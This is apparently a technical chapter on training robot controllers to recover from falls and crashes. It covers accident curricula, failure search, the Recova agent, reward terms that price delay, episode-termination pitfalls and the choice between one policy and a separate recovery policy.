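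In *HiFAR*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) hand-designed a two-stage curriculum for the Booster T1, a humanoid 118 centimetres tall. In the first stage, the robot starts each episode in one of six poses, three face down and three face up, taken from hand-designed get-up movements. It uses only the joints that swing its limbs forwards and backwards. The simulated joints have a wider range and stronger motors than the real ones, which makes it easier to find a way to stand up. During training, the reward for standing rose in four steps as the policy learned to get up from one pose after another.

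The second stage adds the hip joints that move the legs sideways, falls that leave the legs crossed, uneven ground and random pushes. It also imposes the real robot's limits on joint angle, speed and torque. The policy network needs new inputs and outputs for the extra joints. Their connection weights start at zero, which preserves what the policy learned in the first stage.

The real robot got up in all 40 trials, taking an average of 2.7 seconds in the 20 from its back and 2.9 seconds in the 20 from its front. It also got up from its side, from a sitting position and with its legs crossed, though Chen and colleagues give no counts for these. They argue that the robot would have struggled to learn in a single stage, but they report no single-stage run, so their results don't show how much the curriculum helped.

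### Searching for the accidents that still happen

A well-trained policy fails so rarely that its remaining weaknesses are hard to find. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical policy fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A designer who tested it at random would need more episodes than the whole of training for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single fall.

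Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, which are the initial pose for the humanoid and the shape of the track for a simulated car. The final policy produces too few failures to train such a network, so they used records from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker and failed more often. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions at random, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy fails.

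In the median case over five trained policies, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the search to make the car hit a wall and 3,100 times as many to make the humanoid fall. Including the time spent training the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, for which random testing would have taken about three days.

The method depends on the weaker policies failing in much the same situations as the final one. If the final policy has a new weakness, the predictor may miss it. A second test suggests this was not a serious problem here. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often the humanoid falls overall, which works only if the search reaches most kinds of failure. They reliably estimated the rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

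*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) improved the search with a program that repeatedly changes the features of a condition that most affect its predicted risk, rather than picking the riskiest of many random conditions. In tests on parking, driving and a walking humanoid, the program found 50 per cent more failures. The failures also differed more from one another, which makes them more useful for training.

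Both searches test finished policies and do not train recovery, but a designer could use their results to train it. They find conditions that lead to an accident, so the designer can continue the simulation after the fall or crash and save the resulting states as starting points for recovery practice.

Crash-scenario mining is a simpler way to collect such states. During ordinary training, the simulator keeps a short record of recent states and saves one of them when the policy crashes. Later episodes can restart from it, perhaps with the car turned slightly to one side. The policy practises avoidance if the saved state is from two seconds before the impact, damage reduction if it is from just before, and recovery only if it is from after.

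*DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, applies a related method to Racetrack, a simple game in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. The training program saves some of the states the car passes through, and the thesis compares several rules for choosing them, including one based on crashes. The program regularly tests the policy from different regions of the map and starts more episodes where the policy is least safe. It also adjusts how often it uses the saved states, so that the policy does not lose its ability to drive from the normal starting line. The resulting policies scored well on safety both from that line and from states all over the map. But hitting a wall ends the episode in Racetrack, so the policies learned only to avoid crashes.

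Stored crashes also go out of date as the policy learns. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had made the humanoid fall during training. This took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a new fall, far fewer than random testing. But one of the five policies had learned to handle every stored condition and still fell from others. A collection of crashes therefore needs regular updates with new ones from the current policy.

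### Recova: a coding agent that looks for failures

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) uses a coding agent for much of this search. The agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them and revises them based on the results. The robots are two-armed workstations that pack a pencil box, stack rings on a peg, and draw and discard mahjong tiles. A small mistake, such as a ring caught on the tip of the peg, can block the rest of the task.

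The agent builds a simulated copy of the workstation from camera recordings and the robot's recorded movements. It adjusts the objects' positions and the way they touch until a replayed movement matches the real video. It then attempts the task in this copy. When an attempt fails, the agent diagnoses the problem, names a repair, such as "push the stuck ring down", and writes and tests a program that performs it. The agent developed 25 of these repairs, six or seven for each task. Successful attempts provide training data for the task policy, and successful repairs provide it for a separate recovery policy.

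The accidents in this system come from the robot's own attempts at the task, so they are likely to resemble those it will have later. Running the real robots then adds the failures that the simulated copy missed. While the task policy runs, a second model monitors the camera feeds and activates the recovery policy when something has gone wrong. If no known repair works, a person demonstrates a new one, which is added to the training data for the next round.

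Liu and colleagues tested each version of the system 20 times on each of the four real tasks. The original task policy succeeded in 19 of the 80 trials (23.8 per cent). After further training on data from the real robots, it succeeded in 62 (77.5 per cent), and with the recovery policy switched on, in 70 (87.5 per cent). Most of the improvement therefore came from a better task policy. During data collection for one of the tasks, people had to step in in seven of the eight episodes in the first round and none of the seven in the fourth.

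The system succeeded in 78.8 and 64.9 per cent of trials on two simulated benchmarks when it used recovery programs instead of the learned recovery policy. The best published results for competing systems were 71.7 and 38.0 per cent.

Both policies learn by imitating successful examples, without a reward for speed, and Liu and colleagues report no recovery times. The monitoring model checks for trouble every ten seconds and typically takes 4.5 seconds to respond, so the robot may lose more than ten seconds before a repair begins. *Recova* provides good evidence for its way of finding accidents but little evidence about fast recovery.

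### Too many accidents, or accidents that are too severe

If half of all episodes start with an accident, the controller can lose up to half of its practice on the ordinary task. More training can make up for this, but a network of limited size may still have to compromise between starting states, whereas a perfect policy would do as well as possible from every one. Kakade and Langford warn that the policy with the best score on the training starts can then do poorly in ordinary use.

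They suggest training on a mixture, (1 − β)μ + βD, in which D is the distribution of ordinary starts, μ is the broader one and β is the share of ordinary starts. The humanoid system mentioned earlier uses roughly this mixture with β = 0.85, since it reserves 15 per cent of its simulated robots for recovery practice. No formula gives the right β for a particular machine, so the designer has to measure performance on the ordinary task and on recovery separately, and change the mixture if either gets worse.

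Too much failure early in training can also stop the policy from exploring. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes this risk for simulated cars that keep driving after a collision. An untrained car collects so many penalties that the estimate of future reward, which guides learning, can become too low, and much of the car's experience is useless for training. The paper recommends that the cars also earn enough positive rewards, especially at the start.

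Episodes that start from an unrecoverable accident are wasted. If a drone is upside down and falling ten centimetres above the ground, every action ends in the same crash. Since no action does better than any other, the policy learns nothing, and random variation in the result only adds noise to the update. Biagiola and Tonella exclude such cases from their tests by allowing only conditions that a policy could in principle solve. In the parking task, for instance, no other car may occupy the target space.

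A policy can fail to learn from a survivable accident if random actions almost never lead to recovery. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states with the goal at one end, where one action leads towards the goal and the other two lead away from it. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, although repeating one action would get it there. A robot that needs a long series of correct movements to free a trapped arm faces a similar problem. The designer can begin with easier versions of the accident or, for a fallen robot, have the simulator help lift the body early in training.

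A policy has a success rate of zero both on accidents that are impossible to survive and on those it has not yet learned to survive. A program that drops every accident with a zero success rate will therefore drop some that the policy could learn to survive later, so the designer should try the dropped accidents again as the policy improves. The final test should also include them, because leaving them out would raise the success rate without any improvement in the policy.

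## Rewards that make recovery fast

A controller trained on well-chosen accidents has an incentive to recover quickly only if its reward depends on how long recovery takes. Designers commonly create this dependence in four ways. Each also changes how much risk the controller will accept, and a reward that strongly favours speed can teach it a quick way of getting up that often fails.

### Four ways to price delay

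Suppose an accident happens at step 0, the controller recovers at step T, and the time limit is L steps. The table gives the return for a plain bonus, which does not penalize delay, and for the four methods that do. Only the return in the third row is discounted.

| Method | Return if the controller recovers at step T | Return if it never recovers | Value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 on recovery | 1 | 0 | None |
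| The same bonus, with a penalty of c for every step before recovery | 1 − cT | −cL | Each step saved is worth c |
| The same bonus, discounted by γ per step | γᵀ | 0 | Each step saved raises the return by a factor of 1/γ |
| The same bonus, but only before a deadline D | 1 if T ≤ D, otherwise 0 | 0 | None, except for meeting the deadline |
| Reward of 1 for every step in the normal state | L − T | 0 | Each step saved is worth 1 |

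The last method rewards speed indirectly, because a robot that stands up sooner has more steps left to collect the reward. The 5 points per step that Gymnasium's humanoid earns for an upright torso would work this way if its episodes continued after a fall. A plain penalty of 1 per step gives −T for a recovery and −L for a failure. This is the same scale shifted down by L, so in theory the two rewards should lead to the same behaviour.

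In practice, different rewards for reaching the same goal can train quite different policies. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three rewards on a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The first subtracted 1 per step until the fingertip came to rest at the target. The second added 1 for every step inside the target, and the third did the same but also subtracted the distance to the target whenever the fingertip was outside it. They trained 30 policies with each reward. Policies learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with the step penalty. But once trained, the step-penalty policies reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one, and they stayed there longer.

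One possible reason, which the experiment did not isolate, is that the step-penalty episodes ended when the arm reached the target, so the arm started again and got more practice at reaching. In the other two versions, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and under a good policy the arm sat on the target for most of those steps. On real robot arms, policies trained with the step penalty were only slightly faster than those trained with a distance-based reward.

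A step penalty doesn't reward partial progress, so an untrained policy can learn from it only if it sometimes succeeds by luck. Vasan and colleagues judged about 10 successes in 20,000 steps to be enough. A fallen humanoid will rarely succeed that often, so most recovery rewards add terms for partial progress, such as head height. Controllers can exploit these terms. A later section covers this problem and potential-based shaping, which adds such terms without changing which policy is best.

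### A fast manoeuvre and a careful one

Suppose a fallen robot can get up in two ways. The fast manoeuvre takes 50 steps and works with probability 0.8. The careful one takes 150 steps and works with probability 0.98. If either fails, the robot stays down until the episode ends at step 500. The reward for recovery is 1.

On average the fast manoeuvre leaves the robot down for 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 500 = 140 steps, and the careful one for 0.98 × 150 + 0.02 × 500 = 157 steps. With a penalty of c per step and no discounting, the expected returns are

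fast: 0.8 − 140c

careful: 0.98 − 157c

Without a penalty, the careful manoeuvre's expected reward is 0.18 higher than the fast one's. The penalty reduces the careful manoeuvre's expected reward by 17c more, so the fast manoeuvre has the higher expected reward once c exceeds 0.18/17, or about 0.0106. Raising c from 0.010 to 0.011 would therefore lower the best policy's success rate from 98 to 80 per cent.

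Discounting can have the same effect with no penalty at all:

| Discount factor | Fast manoeuvre | Careful manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.484 | 0.98 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.217 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.761 | 0.98 × 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 0.843 |

The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.998. Many designers use 0.99 by default, which in this example is enough to make the controller choose the manoeuvre that fails one time in five.

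Discounting is therefore a hidden delay penalty, and a line of algebra gives its size:

γᵀ = 1 − (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

The right side is a bonus of 1 minus a per-step penalty that starts at 1 − γ (0.01 for γ = 0.99) and shrinks over time. The total penalty never exceeds 1, whereas the total of an undiscounted penalty keeps growing until the episode ends.

The discount applies per step, so its effect in seconds depends on how often the controller acts. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward loses half its value for every 1.4 seconds of delay at 50 steps per second, and for every third of a second at 200 steps per second. If a designer speeds up the control loop without changing γ, a reward the same number of seconds away counts for less.

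*Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses this kind of reward, 1 on reaching the goal and 0 elsewhere, and interprets a higher return as fewer steps to the goal. That is correct under its assumption that actions have deterministic outcomes. When attempts can fail, the return depends on reliability as well as speed. For example, a policy that never failed would earn the same 0.484 as the fast manoeuvre if it recovered in about 72 steps.

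The time limit also matters, because a failed robot is penalised until the episode ends. If episodes lasted 1,500 steps instead of 500, the fast manoeuvre would leave the robot down for 340 steps on average and the careful one for only 177, so the careful manoeuvre would score better whatever the size of the penalty. A reward for every step in the normal state also favours the fast manoeuvre in the short episodes, by 360 to 343, and the careful one in the long episodes, by 1,323 to 1,160. The preference switches at an episode length of about 594 steps. A heavier penalty therefore favours speed over reliability only when episodes end fairly soon after a failure. If a real failure would leave the robot on the floor for an hour, a short training episode penalises failure far too little.

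Experiments on robot arms, which involve no accidents, show a similar trade-off. *SpeedTuning* (2026) trains a policy that sets how fast a robot carries out a task, with a reward of v^β for speed v. A large β lowered the success rate. With β = 0, only the discount factor encouraged speed, and training became unstable, which is a reason to penalize delay explicitly. *AutoSpeed* (2026) tested one version that let a robot move at one to two times its original speed and another that allowed two to four times. The slower version succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts. The faster one succeeded in 70 per cent and cut the average episode from 304 to 145 steps. Both beat the original policy's 64 per cent, so a policy that is far from optimal can become both faster and more reliable.

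### Real deadlines and training time limits

A deadline suits a task with a fixed penalty for being late, such as bringing a power grid's voltage back within a required time after a short circuit. A deadline also changes how much risk is worth taking. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a car in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5, while overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

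With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue always arrives, while one that always overtakes arrives with probability (8/9)⁹, or 35 per cent. With nine steps left, the probability of arriving in time is 0.5⁹, or 0.2 per cent, for staying in the queue and 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent, for overtaking. A policy can switch between the two according to the time left only if it observes that time. Pardo and colleagues found that a policy with this information learned to adjust its risk to the time left, while policies without it learned various fixed mixtures of the two actions.

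Most training episodes have a time limit only because the designer wants to start new ones. If the algorithm treats this limit as a real ending, it ignores any rewards that would have come afterwards. In one of Pardo and colleagues' tests, a one-legged hopping robot that observed the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It gained some distance but would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A recovery policy could likewise lunge into a standing pose it cannot hold.

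The remedy is bootstrapping, which adds an estimate of the future reward from the state in which the time limit ended the episode. With this correction, the hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes and then hopped for at least a million steps.

### The arm-assisted fall controller

A delay penalty is a poor fit for a robot that is still falling, because every step it spends softening the impact costs reward. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, avoided this kind of conflict by paying for the result only at the end. Their four-legged robot has six seconds to reach a target, and its task reward is

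r = (1/Tᵣ) × 1/(1 + d²) during the last Tᵣ seconds, and 0 before that

where d is the distance to the target and Tᵣ is one second. The window has to be long enough that the robot must stop at the target, because otherwise it learns to leap or lean towards it at the last moment. Penalties for effort and impacts apply throughout.

A comparison policy received the same task reward at every step. It learned to move as fast as possible, and it was not run on the real robot for fear of damage. In simulation it could reliably cross a gap of 0.65 metres, compared with 1.2 metres for the policy with the late reward. But the late reward made training less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail.

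Rudin and colleagues also found that discounting can encourage a robot to delay moving. Walking incurs an effort penalty, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that comes 250 steps later counts for 8 per cent as much. Their robot therefore learned to wait and then sprint, until they added a penalty for standing still far from the target. They suggested using the late reward for recovery from falls as well.

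*Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (Ma, Farshidian and Hutter, 2023) trains a fall recovery policy for ALMA, a 58-kilogram robot with four legs and an arm. Each training episode starts with the body and joints in a random state, and the simulator switches off the motors for between 0.04 and 1.50 seconds. Short delays represent falls that the robot detects early, and long ones represent cases where it has already hit the ground. The policy receives no reward while the motors are off because it cannot affect the outcome.

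Once the motors come back on, penalties for collisions, changes in momentum and sudden changes in force encourage a soft landing. Other penalties discourage high torques, fast joint movement and abrupt commands. The standing reward applies only in the last two seconds of the episode. It depends on the height of the torso, up to half a metre, how level the torso is and how close the joints are to their normal stance.

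Ma and colleagues tested the policy in 2,560 simulated falls. They counted an episode as a success if it ended with the torso more than half a metre high and the joints almost still. The robot succeeded in 98.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 95.2 per cent for a policy trained in the same way with the arm locked. During the fall, the torso also accelerated much less than it did with the robot's two existing emergency responses, which either freeze the joints or damp their movement. In one recovery, the robot tried to jump up, lost its balance, caught itself with its arm and a front knee, and pushed itself upright.

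Both policies in the locked-arm comparison had the late reward, so the comparison shows the value of the arm, not the late reward. In a more relevant test, the team tripled the standing reward, and the robot's movements hardly changed. A robot that is already standing when the window opens collects the full reward at either weight. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose the weight as carefully as c in the worked example, where a change of a tenth switched the best manoeuvre.

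A late reward could still encourage the robot to stay down until just before the reward began. The robot did something similar when its policy could observe the remaining time. It rose halfway, rested on its joint limits, and moved quickly into its normal stance just before the reward window opened. After a failed attempt, it sometimes stopped trying to get up because too little time remained for the reward to outweigh the effort. This policy's average return was 12.9, the same as that of a policy that could not observe the remaining time, so the return alone would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

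Ma and colleagues removed the clock from the policy's inputs. Without it, the policy could not delay getting up until the reward started, and it got up promptly and always tried again after failing. They kept the clock as an input to the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is used only in training. When the critic lacked both the clock and other information available only in simulation, the policy failed to learn the task. Pardo and colleagues' advice to include the remaining time in the policy's inputs applies to real deadlines, but ALMA's deadline was only a training device.

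### Changing the reward as recovery proceeds

The standing reward can also rise gradually. Deng, Rossini and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Recover*, tried this on two simulated four-legged robots with wheels for feet, KYON and the Unitree Go2-W. They randomise each robot's orientation and joint angles, drop it from 1.1 metres with its motors off, and let it settle for two seconds. The policy then has a four-second episode that never ends early. A robot lying on its back may have to roll or swing its legs far from their normal angles, and a constant penalty for leaving those angles discourages such movements. Deng and colleagues therefore multiply some of the reward terms by

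DS = (a × t / T)ᵏ

where t is the time since the start of the episode and T is its length. They set a = T/2 and k = 3, which reduces the formula to (t/2)³. With t in seconds, the multiplier is 0.125 after one second, 1 after two, 3.4 after three and 8 after four.

The full reward at each step is

r = DS × posture + height + orientation + CW × (collisions + DS × smoothness) + wheel speed

The posture term penalises joint angles that differ from the normal stance, and the smoothness terms penalise torque, joint speed, acceleration and abrupt commands. Only these terms gain weight during an episode. Height and orientation have full weight from the first step, so the robot still earns more reward by rising early. The other weight, CW, rises from 0.3 towards 1 over the whole of training, which lets the robot find a way to stand before the penalties for rough movement take full effect.

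For the ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its contribution, they trained the same system without DS:

| Test | With DS | Without DS |
|---|---|---|
| KYON, flat ground | 99.1 per cent | 96.4 per cent |
| Go2-W, flat ground | 97.8 per cent | 94.1 per cent |
| KYON, uneven ground not used in training | 78.6 per cent | 61.8 per cent |

On flat ground, success on KYON required a torso height above 0.42 metres at the last step, joints within 0.5 radians of the normal stance and almost no joint movement. In 2,048 trials per policy, KYON failed about 18 times with DS and 74 times without it. In most failures without DS, the front legs started near their normal angles. The policy avoided moving them and used only the hind legs to try to lift the robot, which got stuck. This fits the explanation that a constant posture penalty makes the robot too conservative.

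The timing of the penalties may not account for the whole gain. Over four seconds, (t/2)³ averages 2, so DS also doubles the average weight of posture and smoothness relative to height and orientation. Deng and colleagues don't report a version with those terms doubled throughout, which would have separated the two effects. KYON reached its target height within 0.7 seconds with DS, but they give no recovery time without it and compare only success rates. On uneven ground, KYON often fell again after getting up, especially on stairs.

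*Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots via Force-Guided Learning* (Hou, Yu et al., 2026) changes the reward over the course of training rather than within an episode. The robot has two wheeled legs and no arms. The first set of rewards trains it to raise its upper body, the second to stand and the third to drive. Training moves to the next set when two-thirds of the simulated robots exceed a given height. The complete system recovered in 99.8 per cent of simulated trials on flat ground, while a version that used the driving rewards from the start never recovered. The driving rewards penalise effort and unusual posture more heavily, but they also differ in other ways, so the result supports the sequence as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

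### Counterweights to speed

If a robot's reward depends only on how soon it stands, the best policy will usually drive its motors at their limits, first one way and then the other. This can overheat motors, break gears and throw the robot onto its other side. Designers add penalties for the main kinds of rough movement:

| Counterweight | Typical penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Sum of τ² over all joints | Limits effort and motor heating |
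| Impact | Contact force, or acceleration of the body or feet | Limits damage from landing |
| Jerk | Squared change in the command from one step to the next | Prevents sudden reversals |

Jerk is strictly the rate at which acceleration changes, but it is easier to limit it by penalising changes in the command, because the simulator already has the current and previous commands. Squaring the terms penalises one violent effort more than several mild ones. For example, applying twice the torque for half as long doubles the total penalty.

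An impact lasts only a few milliseconds, so its penalty can have little effect among thousands of ordinary steps. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for a humanoid that climbs and vaults over obstacles, penalises foot acceleration above 30 metres per second squared and lets the penalty fade over about 0.06 seconds. A hard landing therefore reduces the reward over several steps, which encourages the robot to slow each foot before it touches the ground. A designer can also set the desired speed directly. *ROOF* (2026), which trains a humanoid to get up under a low obstacle, at first rewards it for raising its head at 0.25 metres per second or more. Later in training, the reward peaks at a target speed and falls if the head rises faster or slower.

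Penalising effort too heavily can stop recovery altogether. A robot that lies still uses almost no torque, so the reward for standing has to outweigh the penalty for getting up. *PCHC* (2026) penalises both squared torque and mechanical power when a humanoid rises from lying face down, and warns that large coefficients may keep it from standing. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) measured a similar effect by varying the effort weight from 0.05 to 20 for a simulated human arm that had to press the correct button. Weights of about 2 and above tended to lower the success rate and made the arm slower.

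### How ending the episode changes a penalty

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that many algorithms implicitly assign zero value to everything after an episode ends. If every step carries a penalty, a policy can then improve its return by ending the episode early, even by failing.

This could easily happen with the two manoeuvres. The fast one becomes better than the careful one at c = 0.0106, where both have an expected return of about −0.68. If the episode also ended whenever the robot tipped too far over, the robot could tip over at once and get almost 0. That would be its best choice for any c above about 0.0062, so a penalty large enough to make the fast manoeuvre better than the careful one would make tipping over better than both.

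The safest remedy is not to end episodes early on failure, as Ma's and Deng's teams did by using episodes of fixed length. Otherwise, the designer has to penalize early termination. A penalty of c for every remaining step makes quitting exactly as bad as lying on the floor until the end. Hou and colleagues end an episode when the robot has been on the ground for more than ten seconds, and impose a large penalty for it. Vasan and colleagues instead treat running out of time as an interruption. The arm moves to a new starting position, loses, for example, 20 points for the reset, and must continue towards the same target. At −1 per step, if it runs out of time three times at 100 steps each and then succeeds in 25, its return is −385.

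*Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (Yin, Zhang and Shi, 2026) combines several of these techniques for a four-legged robot that carries bulky loads between obstacles. The robot receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty on every step. The episode ends with a further penalty if the robot runs out of time, hits an obstacle with its body or gets stuck. Without the penalty for getting stuck, a robot that could not reach its goal could stop moving to end the episode and avoid the penalty on later steps.

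A delay penalty may also have no useful effect. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) warns that time penalties encourage quick failure when failure ends the episode. It tested them in a simulated maze by adding them to a reward learned from demonstrations. Episodes averaged 112 steps without a penalty, and 112, 111 and 119 steps with penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The learned reward probably outweighed the smaller penalties, and the largest one made the policy slower.

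Positive rewards discourage a policy from ending the episode early, because it would lose future rewards. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trains a walking exoskeleton to withstand pushes, keeps rewards positive so that the policy learns to act cautiously instead of ending episodes. But rewarding every step may also lead a policy to delay finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two steps to a goal, each with its own reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back to repeat the first step increases the total return unless that step's reward is less than about 2 per cent of the last step's. In recovery training, the normal state should therefore give clearly more reward per step than any state on the way to it, and the episode should continue after the robot reaches it.

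Random endings, like those that Yang and colleagues used, can also discourage slow recovery. Chen and colleagues end the episode with probability 0.01 per step while their parkour humanoid is tipped more than 63 degrees from upright. If the robot stays tipped over, the episode lasts another 100 steps on average, or two seconds. The chance that the episode is still running after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, so the rule acts as an extra discount factor of 0.99 for as long as the robot is tipped over. This encourages the robot to get upright quickly if the rewards ahead are positive, but if they are negative, it can benefit from staying down until the episode ends.

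*CaT* (2024) extends the idea to limits on quantities such as torque. The further the robot exceeds a limit, the higher the probability δ that its future rewards stop, although the simulation continues. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) found a flaw in combining CaT with ordinary penalties. CaT multiplies the whole reward, including its negative terms, by 1 − δ, so at δ = 0.9 a power penalty of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05. At δ = 1, when the robot is breaking the limit most severely, the penalty disappears. The paper replaces each penalty with a bounded positive reward for the desired behaviour, such as using little power, so that a violation always reduces the robot's reward.

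## One policy for everything or a separate recovery policy

After choosing the accidents and writing the rewards, a designer has to decide how many policies to train. One network can learn both the ordinary task and recovery, or a task policy can hand control to a separate recovery policy when something goes wrong. The second design needs a switch, which is a rule or another network that chooses which policy acts at each step.

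| | Single policy | Separate recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The same inputs in every state | Different inputs for each policy, suited to the states it works in |
| Detecting the accident | No explicit detection, since the network responds to whatever state it observes | The switch detects it |
| Returning to the task | The same network carries on | The switch hands control back |
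| Reward | One reward covers both jobs | Each policy has its own |

### The 2019 ANYmal controller

*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) uses three separate policies to control ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. The self-righting policy brings the robot from any fallen pose into a sitting position with all four feet on the ground. The second policy stands it up, and the third walks at a commanded speed. Each policy was trained separately in simulation, with its own reward and starting states. Self-righting episodes began with the robot dropping from half a metre with its joints at random angles, while walking episodes began near the standing pose and ended if the robot fell.

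The policies also observe different things. ANYmal normally estimates its speed and height partly from its legs, assuming that the feet on the ground stay still. After a fall, the feet slip or lose contact and these estimates drift, so the self-righting policy uses neither. It observes the direction of gravity, the body's rotation, the joints' positions and recent movements, and its own last command. The standing policy also observes the body's speed, and the walking policy observes all of these plus the body's height and the commanded speed.

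A fourth network, the selector, picks one of the three policies 50 times per second. Lee and colleagues trained it after the three policies were finished, in episodes that began from any of those policies' starting states. Its reward resembles the walking reward, so it is rewarded for getting the robot walking again as well as upright. It receives the same observations as the walking policy, plus its own previous choice, with no separate signal that an accident has happened or that recovery is over.

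The selector needs a reliable estimate of the robot's height, because a robot lying flat on its belly is as level as a standing one. Lee and colleagues trained another network to estimate height from the body's orientation and the joint measurements, which do not drift. Its estimates matched a simulation of the same movement to within about a centimetre. Without this network, the selector sometimes chose walking while the robot was still on the ground, and in one test the robot jumped up and hit itself.

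The real ANYmal robot righted itself within five seconds from all 50 fallen poses tested. In 50 more trials, Lee and colleagues disturbed it while it stood or walked, for example by kicking it. Across all the trials, it fell more than 100 times and failed to recover three times, a success rate of about 97 per cent. Self-righting failed when a joint had turned through a full circle or more, which had almost never happened in training. The researchers tested the robot only on flat ground and expected the controller to fail on steep or rough ground.

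Lee and colleagues first wrote the switching rules by hand. The rules included a half-second wait after self-righting to let the speed and height estimates settle, and in one awkward case they triggered the standing policy too early and the robot fell. They did not measure the success rate of the handwritten rules, so the size of the learned selector's advantage is unknown.

### Recovery RL and switching on predicted risk

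The switch can also act before the accident. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a network to estimate the risk of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state already breaks a safety rule, for example because the robot has hit something, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over what may happen next, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor for risk. If a collision is certain in n steps, the risk is γⁿ.

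The network first learns from recorded data that include some violations. The recovery policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest estimated risk. During the task, control then works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The network estimates the risk of that action.
3. If the risk is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the recovery policy's action instead.

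The check repeats at every step, so the task policy regains control as soon as its proposed action is acceptable. In an invented example with γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, a robot heading for a wall switches to the recovery policy five steps before impact, because 0.8⁵ (0.33) is above the threshold and 0.8⁶ (0.26) is below it. A lower threshold would give the recovery policy more time but interrupt the task more often.

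Switching between policies complicates learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward and the recovery policy backs the robot away. If the training data record only the backward move, the task policy never learns what its own proposal led to and may keep proposing to drive forward. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the actual outcome. The recovery policy then becomes part of the task policy's environment, where a risky proposal leads to a retreat.

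"Recovery RL: Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Recovery Zones" tested its method on six simulated tasks and on a real robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Measured by task successes relative to violations, the method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as efficient on the real robot. These figures measure avoidance, because each episode ended at the first violation and the recovery policy never had to deal with an accident that had already happened.

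### Conflict at the switching boundary

Switching between the task policy and the recovery policy based on a check at every step can leave the machine stuck. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a simulated robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot straight toward the target until the estimated risk crosses the threshold near the obstacle. The recovery policy then backs the robot away, the risk drops, and the task policy drives it forward again, so the robot goes back and forth at the boundary. Wang and colleagues found that robots could get stuck even after both policies had finished training.

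Their remedy adds a term to the task policy's reward during training:

b = α × f(risk) × (a · a_rec)

The factor f rises from about 0 in safe states to 1 in risky ones, and α sets the size of the term. The last factor is the dot product of the task policy's action a and the recovery policy's action a_rec. It is positive if the two actions point the same way and negative if they oppose each other. The task policy therefore loses reward for pushing towards the obstacle when the recovery policy would retreat.

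Wang and colleagues then switched off the recovery policy and tested what the task policies had learned. Compared with training without the extra reward, one version of f cut the number of steps in unsafe states from 8.0 to 4.3, and the other cut it to 5.8. Task reward fell by about 5 or 6 per cent. The benefit was small during training with the recovery policy active, where the ratio of average reward to average number of unsafe steps rose only from 2.56 to about 2.67. Wang and colleagues did not count how often robots got stuck, so these results are only indirect evidence that the extra reward stops the back-and-forth movement. The extra reward could not replace the recovery policy, because the robot broke more safety rules during training when it had no recovery policy.

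A designer can also use two thresholds, a high one for starting recovery and a lower one for ending it. The robot then gets well clear of the obstacle before the task policy resumes, which prevents rapid switching between policies. However, a task policy that has learned nothing from the episode may drive straight back toward the obstacle.

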